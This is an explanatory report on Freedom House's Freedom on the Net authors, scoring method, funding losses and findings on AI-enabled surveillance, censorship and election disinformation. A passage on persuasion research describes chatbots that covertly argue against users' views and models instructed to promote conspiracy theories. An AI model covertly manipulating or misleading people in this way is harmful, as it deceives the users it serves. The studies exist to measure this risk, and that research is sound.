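# The Freedom on the Net researchers at Freedom House and their work on AI, surveillance and internet freedom

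## Who writes Freedom on the Net and how it is made

Freedom House is a nonprofit organization in Washington that researches and campaigns for political rights and civil liberties around the world. First Lady Eleanor Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie, the Republican who had just lost a presidential election to her husband, founded it in 1941 to rally Americans against Nazi Germany (Freedom House, 2026). Its flagship publication, *Freedom in the World*, rates countries on how free their people are overall. *Freedom on the Net* rates countries on internet freedom.

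*Freedom on the Net* has come out every year since 2011, after a pilot in 2009. Each edition gives every country it covers an internet freedom score out of 100 and opens with an essay on the year's main trends. A higher score has meant more freedom since the 2019 edition, when Freedom House reversed the scale to match *Freedom in the World*. The scores reflect factors such as website blocking, internet shutdowns, state surveillance and arrests for online speech. AI has become a regular subject of the essays but has a much smaller place in the scores because of the scoring method.

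### The researchers

Adrian Shahbaz is the longest-standing of the three main authors. He came to Freedom House in 2013 from research posts at the United Nations, the European Parliament and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and worked as research manager for *Freedom on the Net*, according to openDemocracy's author profile, *Adrian Shahbaz*. By 2018 he was research director for technology and democracy, and in that job he built a wider program around the report. The program included Election Watch for the Digital Age, which tracks the risk of censorship, disinformation and violence before national elections. Aspen Institute Romania's *Adrian Shahbaz* credits him as its founder. In April 2022 Freedom House (2022) announced his promotion to vice president for research and analysis, which made him responsible for all of the organization's annual reports, according to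 a National Press Foundation biography. He still commented on the summary of findings for the 2025 edition. As of November 2026, he no longer appears on Freedom House's *Board & Leadership* page, which lists Yana Gorokhovskaia as director of research and analysis.

Allie Funk was a research analyst on the 2018 edition. She had earlier worked at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers on US surveillance reform and on closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility. She later led Freedom House's technology and democracy program, including *Freedom on the Net*, until 2025. Her Freedom House staff biography lists every edition from 2019 to 2024 among her featured reports.

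Kian Vesteinsson was senior law and tech policy officer at Human Rights Watch before he joined Freedom House, according to the author note to Vesteinsson and Baker's *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship*. As a research analyst, he coauthored the 2023 and 2025 editions of Freedom on the Net, among others. By October 2026 he was deputy director of research, according to Hendrix (2026), *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, a transcript of the launch event for the newest edition. He is the only named author of that edition's essay, Vesteinsson (2026), *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*.

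Three colleagues are often mentioned with them. Grant Baker, a research analyst for technology and democracy, wrote the 2025 essay with Vesteinsson. Jennifer Brody, deputy director of policy and advocacy for technology and democracy, presents the recommendations to governments and companies. Cathryn Grothe, a senior research analyst for democracy studies, was one of the six editors of the 2025 edition.

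The table gives the authors of the main essay in each edition since 2018.

| Edition | Title | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* | Shahbaz |
| 2019 | *The Crisis of Social Media* | Shahbaz, Funk |
| 2020 | *The Pandemic's Digital Shadow* | Shahbaz, Funk |
| 2021 | *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* | Shahbaz, Funk |
| 2022 | *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet* | Shahbaz, Funk, Vesteinsson |
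| 2023 | *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* | Funk, Shahbaz, Vesteinsson |
| 2024 | *The Struggle for Trust Online* | Funk, Vesteinsson, Baker |
| 2025 | *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* | Vesteinsson, Baker |
| 2026 | *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* | Vesteinsson |

These bylines leave out most of the people who did the work. Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) names outside analysts for 42 of the 65 countries. The analysts for the other 23, including those for China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, asked to stay anonymous.

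### From 21 questions to a score

Until the 2024 edition, Freedom House staff invited at least one outside researcher or organization to write a full narrative report on each country and trained them in the method. The outside author submitted the report with draft scores and then attended a regional review meeting, where participants criticized and adjusted the drafts using shared coding guidelines. Staff then edited the reports and reviewed all the scores a final time so that a 3 meant roughly the same thing in every country. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes both this procedure and the cheaper one that replaced it in 2025.

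The scoring itself uses 21 questions, called indicators, in three categories:

- Obstacles to access has five indicators and 25 points. They cover the quality of connections, their price, government control over infrastructure, competition among providers, and the independence of regulators.
- Limits on content has eight indicators and 35 points, for matters such as blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship and covert manipulation of online debate.
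- Violations of user rights has eight indicators and 40 points. Prosecutions, limits on anonymity and encryption, state surveillance, data collection by companies, physical violence and hacking all belong here.

Each indicator is worth between 3 and 6 points, and a freer situation earns more of them. Coders use nearly 100 unscored subquestions as a guide to what to consider, though not all of them matter in every country. A country's score is the sum of its points on the 21 indicators. Freedom House rates a country Free at 70 or above, Partly Free from 40 to 69, and Not Free at 39 or below. The United States scored 73 in 2026, four points above the Partly Free range.

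Iran is a good example of the scoring because its score is so low that readers can trace nearly every point. It scored 13 in the 2025 edition, whose coverage period (the twelve months under assessment) ran from June 2024 to May 2025. Freedom House's *Iran*, the country page for that edition, splits the 13 into 8 points for access, 4 for content and 1 for user rights. For access, Iran got 5 out of 6 for the quality of infrastructure, 1 for affordability and 2 for government control over connectivity. For content, it got 1 point for self-censorship, 1 for the diversity of information and 2 for people's ability to organize online. The single point for user rights was for anonymity and encryption. Iran scored zero on the other 14 indicators, including state surveillance.

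The coders changed only one mark that year, raising the one for government control over connectivity from 1 to 2 because shutdowns had been milder than before. In June 2025, just after the coverage period closed, Israel attacked Iran, and the Iranian government cut off the internet almost completely until the 12-day conflict ended. That shutdown fell into the 2026 edition's period, along with a near-total 20-day shutdown during the protests of January 2026 and one of about 88 days that began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked. The 88-day shutdown is the longest nationwide one *Freedom on the Net* has recorded.

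Iran's score dropped from 13 to 9, according to *فریدام هاوس* (2026), a report by the Persian-language news service Radio Farda. At least half of that four-point drop must have come from indicators other than the one that deals most directly with shutdowns, because that indicator had only 2 points left to lose.

### Where AI comes into the questions

AI is mentioned in two subquestions, though none of the 21 indicators is specifically about it. Under state surveillance, coders consider whether authorities use AI and other advanced technology to watch people online without appropriate oversight. This wording was already in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024 Methodology Questions* (2025). The other subquestion, which is not in the 2024 list, belongs to the indicator on whether censorship is transparent and proportionate. It covers laws and court rulings that require intermediaries to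 restrict content, and it counts generative AI systems (those that produce text, images, audio or video) as intermediaries.

Two other subquestions apply to AI without naming it. One is about governments that buy advanced technology to automate censorship. The other is about covert manipulation. In 2024 it covered automated systems that amplify favored narratives, and the newer wording also covers systems that generate them.

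No country has a separate AI score, and nobody can work out how many points a country has lost because of AI. State surveillance is worth 6 points in total, and AI is one of nine prompts under it. A government could add AI to its monitoring without losing points if the coders thought its older methods already justified its score. If the score is already zero, as Iran's was in 2025, it can't fall further. This limits the index's use for studying AI and repression, because it is least sensitive in the countries where one would most expect to find the two together.

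The AI findings in the essays come from work outside the scoring. Once the scores are done, staff review the countries for common trends. They also keep a separate record of nine "key internet controls", such as whether a government blocked websites, had users arrested, or used progovernment commentators, whom it pays or directs to steer online discussion while posing as ordinary users. A count of countries made this way can be informative, but it depends on what the country researchers noticed and wrote down. If they look harder for AI, the count can go up even if governments do nothing different.

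### The loss of US funding

The US government paid for much of this work for years. The 2018 donors were the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the New York Community Trust, Google, the Internet Society, and Oath, which then owned Yahoo. A multiyear grant from the same bureau was still supporting the project at the start of 2025. The new Trump administration froze foreign aid on January 20 and terminated the grant on March 4, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025).

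Freedom House lost more than 80 percent of its programs and laid off much of its staff, according to a statement that Iyer and Hendrix (2025) quote in *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. Vesteinsson told them that the organization had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers and redesign the project. The 2025 edition went ahead with money from the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google, the Internet Society and its foundation, the New York Community Trust, and Proton, which sells a virtual private network (VPN), a tool people can use to get around censorship.

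That edition still covered all 72 countries, but staff now did the research and reviewed the scores themselves. They consulted independent experts about the scores for most countries. They also replaced the full narrative reports with short summaries, which experts checked for only some countries. For 2026, Freedom House again relied on staff-written summaries and consulted experts on only some countries, as Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*. It also paused coverage of 34 countries, which left 38. Freedom House's *Turkey* (2026), the abridged page for one of those 38, refers readers to the full report from 2024 for more detail.

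The 38 countries are still home to about 71 percent of the world's internet users. Vesteinsson explains that Freedom House chose them to cover a range of regions, regime types and forms of internet control. That is a sensible way to pick case studies, but the 38 are not a random sample of the earlier 72, and some of the headline numbers can no longer be compared from year to year.

The clearest case is the share of internet users who live in Free countries, which fell from 16 percent in the 2025 edition to 9.1 percent in 2026. The 2025 figure also appears in *Leading the Way in the Defense of Freedom*, Freedom House's review of that year's work. Almost all of the drop must come from Free countries that Freedom House stopped covering, not from people losing a free internet. The only country Vesteinsson reports as losing Free status is Georgia, which has fewer than four million people, far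 too few to move a share of the world's users by several points.

Counts of declines are also hard to compare between years, because Freedom House covered fewer countries in 2026. In its *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), conditions worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17. In 2026 they worsened in 16 of 38 and improved in 8. The share of countries with declines rose from 38 to 42 percent, and the share with gains fell from 24 to 21 percent, but this apparent slight worsening may be due only to the choice of countries. A fair comparison would recalculate the 2025 figures for the 38 countries that remain.

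The cut affects comparisons within one country much less, because all 38 countries also had a score the year before. Turkey's 31 in 2026 can be compared with its 31 in 2025, and Iran's 9 with its 13. The change of method is a bigger problem for these comparisons. Outside authors drafted the 2024 scores and staff produced the later ones, so a shift of a point or two between 2024 and 2025 could reflect the change in scorers rather than a change in the country's internet freedom.

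### Critics of the scoring and the money

Political scientists have argued about Freedom House's scoring for decades, though mostly about *Freedom in the World*. Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), criticized it for unclear coding rules, for not publishing component scores, and for adding components together without adequately justifying their weights. *Freedom on the Net* avoids part of this criticism because it publishes each country's scores on all 21 indicators. The objection to adding still applies, since more than a third of Iran's 13 points in 2025 were for decent infrastructure, and a simple sum lets those points offset censorship and surveillance as if they were the same kind of thing.

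Another objection is political bias. In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016), Nils Steiner compared Freedom House's democracy ratings with other indices. He found that Freedom House had favored US allies before 1988, with weaker and less consistent evidence for later years. His study did not cover internet freedom scores, so it gives reason to check them for the same bias but does not show that they have it. Such checks are harder because many country analysts are anonymous, although anonymity is an obvious precaution in places like Russia.

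Freedom House says that its donors "have no influence over the content of our publications" and that private US donations pay for all its work on the United States. This is hard to verify from outside, but there is some indirect evidence for it. Hendrix and Jahangir point out that the US score has fallen substantially over the years, and the State Department was a major funder for most of that time. The latest drop, of three points, came in the 2025 edition, which covers the month when the government canceled the grant. Freedom House attributed the drop to restrictions on civic space. A skeptic could suspect resentment over the grant, but readers can check the stated reasons against the public record.

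Company funding has received less attention, and after 2025 it probably deserves more. Google funds a report that assesses how technology companies collect data and respond to government demands. Proton, a donor to the 2025 edition, sells VPNs, and the 2026 recommendations call for funding anti-censorship tools and opposing rules that would make VPN providers log users' activity. A Proton manager also sat on the panel at the 2026 launch. The recommendations may well be right, and Freedom House was tracking VPN blocking before the US funding ended. But when the advice suits a donor, readers should know who that donor is.

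## How the 2018 to 2023 reports counted AI-assisted repression

The scores in *Freedom on the Net* barely reflect AI, so most of its evidence on AI comes from the essays' counts of countries. The meaning of those counts depends on the criteria for including a country, which were sometimes looser than the headlines suggest.

### Surveillance in the 2018 and 2019 editions

Shahbaz (2018), in *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, found that Chinese companies such as Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk were supplying surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries. He describes systems that combine AI with facial recognition to identify threats to "public order." For example, Zimbabwe's government signed a deal with CloudWalk for a national facial recognition database. Zimbabweans had no say in the deal, under which the country was to send biometric data on millions of them to China, where CloudWalk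 would use it to train its software to recognize darker faces.

The Internet Society, which cosponsored the report, described the 18 more loosely. In the Internet Society's *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with 'Polarized Echo Chambers' Aiding Censorship Efforts*, they are countries that had bought monitoring technology or facial recognition systems from Chinese companies since January 2017. On that wording a country could qualify without any facial recognition, and perhaps without much AI. Either way, the count is about sales. Zimbabwe had signed an agreement, and the data transfer was still to come. (The same edition has another 18 out of 65, for countries that passed new surveillance laws or directives. The two are easy to mix up.)

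The next edition covered social media surveillance, which Shahbaz and Funk (2019) define in *Social Media Surveillance* as collecting and processing personal data from communication platforms, often with automated tools that sort huge numbers of posts in real time. These tools can map who knows whom, guess the attitude behind a post from its wording, and infer where a user has been. At least 40 of the 65 countries had advanced programs of this kind, and 15 of those had started or expanded theirs in the previous year.

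The technology was cheap. Kazakhstan reportedly paid $4.3 million for a tool that used deep learning to "detect materials that discredit the state." The Chinese firm Semptian charged between $1.5 million and $2.5 million to monitor a population of five million, or 30 to 50 cents a person. In a Freedom House press release, Shahbaz called this a "booming, unregulated market."

The programs in the essay were at different stages. London police had already used location tracking and automated analysis of posts to compile secret files on nearly 9,000 activists, many of whom had no criminal record. Vietnam had announced a new surveillance unit, and Nigeria had budgeted for a "Social Media Mining Suite." For Asia, the essay explicitly combines programs in use with programs under development.

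Freedom House's *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019), an abridged version of the edition, went much further. It converted the count of 40 countries into a share of people and concluded that 89 percent of internet users, nearly 3 billion, "are being monitored." The 89 percent can only refer to users in the 65 countries, which together had 87 percent of the world's internet users. Even for those users, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a government that buys monitoring software doesn't necessarily watch everyone in the country, and the count doesn't measure how many people any program reached.

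It also contains no information on how well the programs worked. Shahbaz and Funk cite research that put the accuracy of language-processing tools at 70 to 80 percent, and they found little public evidence that such surveillance works better than less invasive methods at fighting serious crime. They are right not to treat the errors as reassuring, because a tool that misreads a quarter of what it scans can put innocent people on a watch list without their knowledge.

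### The three counts of 2023

AI became the report's main theme in 2023. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) covered 70 countries from June 2022 to May 2023, and more than 85 analysts and advisers contributed to the edition. For the AI findings, staff combined the country reports with their own research and outside sources such as the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database and Graphika, a firm that investigates online influence campaigns.

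| Countries | What qualified | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 47 | Progovernment commentators used covert or deceptive tactics to manipulate online information | None required |
| At least 16 | Someone used AI tools that generate text, images or audio to distort information on political or social issues | Required, but the user could be anyone |
| At least 22 | Rules obliged social media companies to automate content moderation, either explicitly or through tight deadlines for removing banned material | The obligation was enough |

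The count of 47 countries is the largest and has the least to do with AI, because a country could qualify by using only human commentators. In Myanmar, the military ordered thousands of soldiers to spread its messages and harass critics. In Angola, the Israeli company Mind Force ran a network of accounts supporting the ruling party, and one of its employees publicly said that the government was a client. Some groups did use AI, including one in Kyrgyzstan that reportedly paid $350,000 for a network of AI-generated bots that created 150 fake profiles a day.

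Covert manipulation of online opinion has spread. Shahbaz and Funk (2019), in *The Crisis of Social Media*, found political leaders doing this in 38 of 65 countries, or 58 percent. The 2023 figure is 67 percent, so the increase is not just a result of covering more countries. Funk and colleagues include the 2023 figure in an essay on AI because they expect the networks behind this manipulation to adopt generative tools. The figure is best read as a count of governments that already have a use for such tools.

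The count of 16 is the one that directly covers generative AI. In one case, Venezuelan state media shared videos in early 2023 of AI avatars presented as news anchors from a nonexistent international channel. Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) first said that the company Synthesia had produced the videos. In November 2023, Freedom House corrected the essay to say that clients had made them with Synthesia's online tool, a use the company said violated its terms of service. The PDF still has the old wording. The difference matters for anyone deciding whom to regulate, since making propaganda to order is a different problem from failing to police customers.

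Unlike the Venezuelan case, the Nigerian one has no clear link to the state. During the February 2023 election, an AI-manipulated audio clip spread on social media that seemed to capture an opposition presidential candidate planning to rig the vote. Funk and colleagues say the clip threatened to inflame partisan hostility and old doubts about the electoral system. They do not say who made it, how many people heard it or whether it changed any votes.

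Other examples did not come from governments. Imran Khan, by then out of office and in conflict with Pakistan's military-backed establishment, shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing down riot police. In the US Republican primary, a campaign video mixed three fabricated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, who had led the federal response to COVID-19, with three real photos. These are good examples of AI in political deception, but because the 16 includes them, it is not a count of repressive governments.

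### How a removal deadline becomes automated censorship

The 22 is a count of legal obligations, and India's are among the most explicit. Its rules require large social media companies to use automated tools against broad categories of speech, including content that officials have already ordered removed. In early 2023 the government ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's time as chief minister of Gujarat. According to the essay, the rules then required both platforms to scan for other posts sharing the film, without a new order for each.

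In an interview for TIME's *Global Internet Freedom Declines, Aided by AI* (2023), Funk called this "censorship in perpetuity" and said the platforms had to remove every post that *mentions* the documentary. The essay's claim is much narrower and refers only to posts that share it. A filter for any mention would remove criticism of the ban as well as copies of the film.

Other governments create the same pressure without explicitly requiring AI. Vietnam's rules from August 2022 give platforms one day after notice to remove "toxic" content, and the authorities can block platforms that fail to comply. A company facing many such notices may not have time to check each post by hand. If it leaves up a banned post, it could be blocked nationwide, while deleting a lawful post carries little risk. So it has good reason to use software and set it to delete posts when in doubt. Vietnamese officials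 later demanded that companies use AI.

This reasoning works less well for Nigeria, which TIME also lists among the 22. Its code of practice allows 48 hours for removal after a government notice. One person could delete a reported post in that time, so the code would make automation necessary only if notices came in large numbers. Funk and colleagues say it is unclear how far the government has enforced the code since the February 2023 election.

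Freedom House was careless with this number, giving 21 countries in the key findings on its website but 22 in the main text and the PDF. The key findings also say that the laws "mandate or incentivize" automated removal, while the press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), says only that they mandate it. The press release's wording therefore treats laws that only set a tight deadline as if they required the use of AI.

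Funk and colleagues also argue that automation may make censorship less politically risky, an effect no count could capture. A blocked website is visible and can anger the public. When a platform's filter removes a post, the user may blame the platform or never learn that the state was involved. This is plausible, but the essay has no data on whom users blame.

Governments were also starting to censor AI itself. In February 2023 Chinese regulators told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Chinese chatbots refused to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The essay treats these as early signs and gives no total of such cases.

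### What the counts miss

Funk and colleagues say that the count of 16 countries is probably too low. Fact-checkers often can't tell whether AI produced a clip, partly because many AI companies don't require labels, and finding out who made it is even harder. The undercount is probably larger in countries with fewer fact-checkers and independent journalists, where fakes are less likely to be exposed.

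Some of the damage happens without any fake. In April 2023, leaked recordings captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a leading politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his own party colleagues. He said the recordings were machine-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. The essay uses the case to explain the "liar's dividend," which lets a politician dismiss a true recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. A tally of AI-generated content would not include such a case, because the politician benefits from the public's awareness of AI.

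The counts do not measure scale or effect either. A country is listed for any of the nine key internet controls, including the one behind the count of 47, if it occurs there once in twelve months. A country with one troll network therefore counts the same as a country with many. A campaign may also reach few people, as with the poor-quality pro-Beijing videos from another invented station, Wolf News, which Graphika linked to Synthesia's technology.

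Older methods were still more common than either AI practice the essay counted. In the 2023 edition, 55 of the 70 countries punished people for what they expressed online, 45 forced the removal of content, and 41 blocked websites. When protests spread in Iran in 2022, they overwhelmed one of the world's more advanced censorship systems, and the authorities cut off the internet instead. Funk told TIME that AI was increasing the scale of digital repression but had not replaced its traditional forms.

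The press release nonetheless says that AI innovations contributed to the year's global decline in internet freedom. The essay gives little support for this. It attributes the largest declines, in Iran, the Philippines, Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua, to shutdowns, blocked websites, prison terms, forced exile and hired trolls, and does not mention AI in explaining any of them.

The essay also says that debate about existential risks from future AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "should not be allowed to overshadow" the harm to internet freedom today. This is a fair request for attention, and the Indian and Vietnamese rules are real present harms. But the essay does not compare the two dangers or argue that the larger one is unlikely. Its own case also relies partly on predictions that progovernment networks will "undoubtedly" use AI more and that the dangers of AI disinformation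 "will skyrocket."

### Whether AI supercharged disinformation

The 2023 edition's best-known prediction is that generative AI "threatens to supercharge online disinformation campaigns." A caption in the PDF uses more cautious wording, describing the technology as "slowly beginning to enhance" them. Later research supports the stronger wording as a description of what AI can do in a conversation, but not yet of its effect on public opinion.

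In an experiment around the 2024 US election, more than 2,000 people chatted for about six minutes with a bot that favored Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. According to AEI, a US think tank, that was about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, and that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

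*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and done paid research beforehand. AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of what it writes. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them, and false claims were about as closely tied to persuasion as true ones.

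That last result suggests that the truth has no built-in advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Models told to promote a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it, just as models told to debunk one lowered it. Instructing models to use only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracies much weaker, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote one. A government that controls its own model could leave out such safeguards.

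But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also point out that a propagandist would find it hard to reproduce their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes and were with people paid to take part.

A test closer to everyday use found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, including one that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, the effect was 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. They conclude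 that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to it. This is a serious but not decisive objection to the 2023 forecast. Covert campaigns are hard to detect, for the same reasons Funk and colleagues gave for their undercount. Adoption is also recent. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms were still experimenting with AI text messages, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

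Most of these studies test whether a chatbot can change someone's mind, but the 2023 essay also warned about pornographic deepfakes of women in public life, such as the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub and the US disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. People often make them to humiliate a woman and drive her out of public debate, and that can work even if no viewer believes the video is real.

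## What the 2024 to 2026 reports say about AI in elections, chatbots and law

The 2023 edition counted 16 countries where people had used generative AI to distort political or social information. Later editions describe such use as frequent but give no new total, so they can't show whether it has spread. Their evidence on AI consists mainly of examples from individual countries and analysis of new laws.

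### AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024

Of the 72 countries in the 2024 edition, 41 held or prepared for nationwide elections during the coverage period. *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024) describes a wide range of uses of AI in these campaigns. In Rwanda, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images supporting President Paul Kagame. In Argentina, Sergio Massa's campaign mocked an earlier remark by his opponent, Javier Milei, by posting an AI-altered video of Milei talking about a private market for organs. Prabowo Subianto, a former military commander facing credible allegations of human rights abuses, won Indonesia's presidency after campaigning with a cuddly AI-generated avatar.

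Opposition politicians also used AI to get around repression. Pakistan's military had imprisoned Imran Khan and barred him from running, so an AI avatar delivered speeches he wrote in prison. The Belarusian opposition invented an AI candidate, Yas Gaspadar, which could speak to voters without risk of arrest.

Chatbots from major companies also gave voters wrong or partly wrong information about how to register or vote by mail, without any propagandist involved.

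Funk and colleagues conclude that disinformation campaigns using generative AI had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes." This is a clear retreat from the 2023 edition's warning that the dangers of AI disinformation "will skyrocket." Funk and Vesteinsson worked on both editions. Funk and colleagues cite OpenAI, which had disrupted influence campaigns linked to China, Iran, Israel and Russia and found that they reached few people. They also cite the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, which found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections.

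Neither source is conclusive. OpenAI could report only the campaigns it caught, which may have been the clumsier ones, and the 4 percent is a share of narratives, not of the people who saw them. The authors say there is a major research gap in detecting such campaigns and their use of AI.

Other research supports their conclusion, though. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), analyzes 215 incidents across 50 countries, an average of about four per country. An incident is evidence that someone used AI, but not that it changed any votes.

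Older methods were common in the same elections. In 25 of the 41 countries, governments blocked websites, restricted social media or cut off the internet. Progovernment commentators were active in at least 21.

### Rules for AI in campaigns

Regulators in at least 11 of the 41 countries issued new rules or official guidance on generative AI in elections. South Korea's rules were among the toughest. Legislators there banned deepfakes in campaign materials for the 90 days before the vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won ($39,000). AI-generated material published before that period had to be labeled, and election regulators could order anything that broke the rules removed.

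Taiwan chose a narrower remedy, which Funk and colleagues consider more proportionate. Candidates can report misleading deepfakes of themselves to social media companies for removal, but only if technical experts at law enforcement agencies confirm that AI generated them. A candidate therefore can't get a genuine recording taken down just by calling it fake. However, this safeguard depends on the independence of experts who work for the state.

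At least 19 US state legislatures had passed laws on AI in elections by July 2024. Michigan requires labels on AI-generated political ads and makes it a crime to use unlabeled AI to deceive voters in the 90 days before an election.

Funk and colleagues say that campaigns' routine use of AI shows the need for clear rules. Voters have an interest in knowing what is fabricated, even if few fabrications change their minds. But a minimal effect on outcomes is a weak basis for long prison sentences, and broad bans can restrict legitimate speech. South Korea's ban would probably have covered Massa's joke about Milei, and perhaps Khan's speeches from prison.

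### Government-backed AI in the 2025 edition

In their 2025 essay, Vesteinsson and Baker shifted their focus from campaigns to the governments building AI. Officials in many countries were pursuing "AI sovereignty," the idea that a state should keep significant control over AI systems, data and cloud computing, for instance by sponsoring its own language models. Freedom House accepts that the economic and security motives are often understandable but sees three dangers when a repressive government pursues it.

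A model built under official oversight may have censorship built into it. Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, released a model called Pathumma that its developers trained to "understand Thai context and culture." Vesteinsson and Baker warn that such projects could treat state censorship as part of the local culture, though they give no example of Pathumma refusing a question.

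Another danger is surveillance. The United Arab Emirates, which has a long record of spying on human rights defenders, announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States in May 2025. US officials have scrutinized G42, the country's leading AI company, over apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms.

The third is isolation from the global internet. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it was designed to work even if the country were completely disconnected. A government with its own chatbots loses less by cutting off foreign ones. The 88-day shutdown of 2026 would have been a good test, but the next edition's account of the shutdown does not mention the platform.

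Many sovereign AI projects still depend on chips and cloud services from US or Chinese companies. Vesteinsson and Baker expect governments to press these suppliers to infringe on human rights, as they have pressed telecom and social media companies for 15 years. The researchers want the suppliers to study each project's human rights risks.

The essay says AI, satellite service and the loss of anonymity will shape the internet. Satellites can bring people online where cables don't reach or war has destroyed them, and Starlink reported six million subscribers in July 2025. But satellite companies need permission to operate. Kazakhstan's government threatened to ban imports of satellite equipment before it reached a deal with Starlink, and officials there say the company agreed to obey the country's information laws. Anonymity is shrinking because governments make websites check who their users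 are. Vietnam, for example, requires social media users to verify their accounts with an identity document or a registered phone number.

In all three areas, a government can control many users by pressuring a few companies. The evidence is much stronger for satellites and anonymity than for AI. For the first two, the essay cites signed agreements and laws in force, but for AI it relies mostly on announcements and on words like "could" and "may."

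Its evidence on influence operations is more concrete. Before Ghana's December 2024 election, a network of automated accounts used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the governing party, which lost. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, government-linked influencers in India and Pakistan flooded social media with inflammatory AI-generated content. Over 15 years, the indicator for online manipulation has fallen more than any of the other 20 indicators. AI can't account for most of that decline, since it began when governments were paying people to post by hand.

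The edition's web version lists 28 of 72 countries with overall declines, while the PDF still lists 27. Kenya had the largest decline, after an internet shutdown and mass arrests during protests.

### The move to narrow AI laws in 2026

Vesteinsson writes that much of the AI policy debate has focused on safety and comprehensive regulation, while recent laws have addressed particular problems such as impersonation or harassment. He gives one case each from Australia, the United Kingdom, India and Mexico.

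The cases show how governments wrote these laws and, in Mexico, how one was used. They can't show how common such laws or abuses are, and Vesteinsson gives no total for either. According to the key findings, officials "abused some laws," but Mexico's is the only AI law whose abuse the essay describes. The cases also don't show that AI changed any country's score. Vesteinsson attributes the year's main declines to other causes, including shutdowns in Iran and Nigeria and a crackdown in Jordan on discussion of regional conflicts.

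The Australian example concerns AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Early research suggests they can harm vulnerable users emotionally and psychologically, especially children. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator announced that its age-assurance framework for under-16s would cover certain AI companies, particularly those offering companions. Services can estimate a user's age from account data or a face scan, or check an identity document.

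Age checks are risky because of the data they create. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed 70,000 photos of identity documents, which users had submitted to dispute Discord's estimates of their age. A similar leak from a companion service could be worse if it tied people's legal names to intimate conversations. Governments can also misuse age checks. A bill in Turkey, which routinely jails people for online criticism, would run the checks through a state identity portal and link every social media account to a real name.

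It is also unclear how well the checks protect children. Australia's social media ban had led to the deletion of about 5 million accounts by March 2026, yet 85 percent of the under-16s in one early survey said they still used social media. Results may differ for companion services, but children would have the same reasons to get around the checks.

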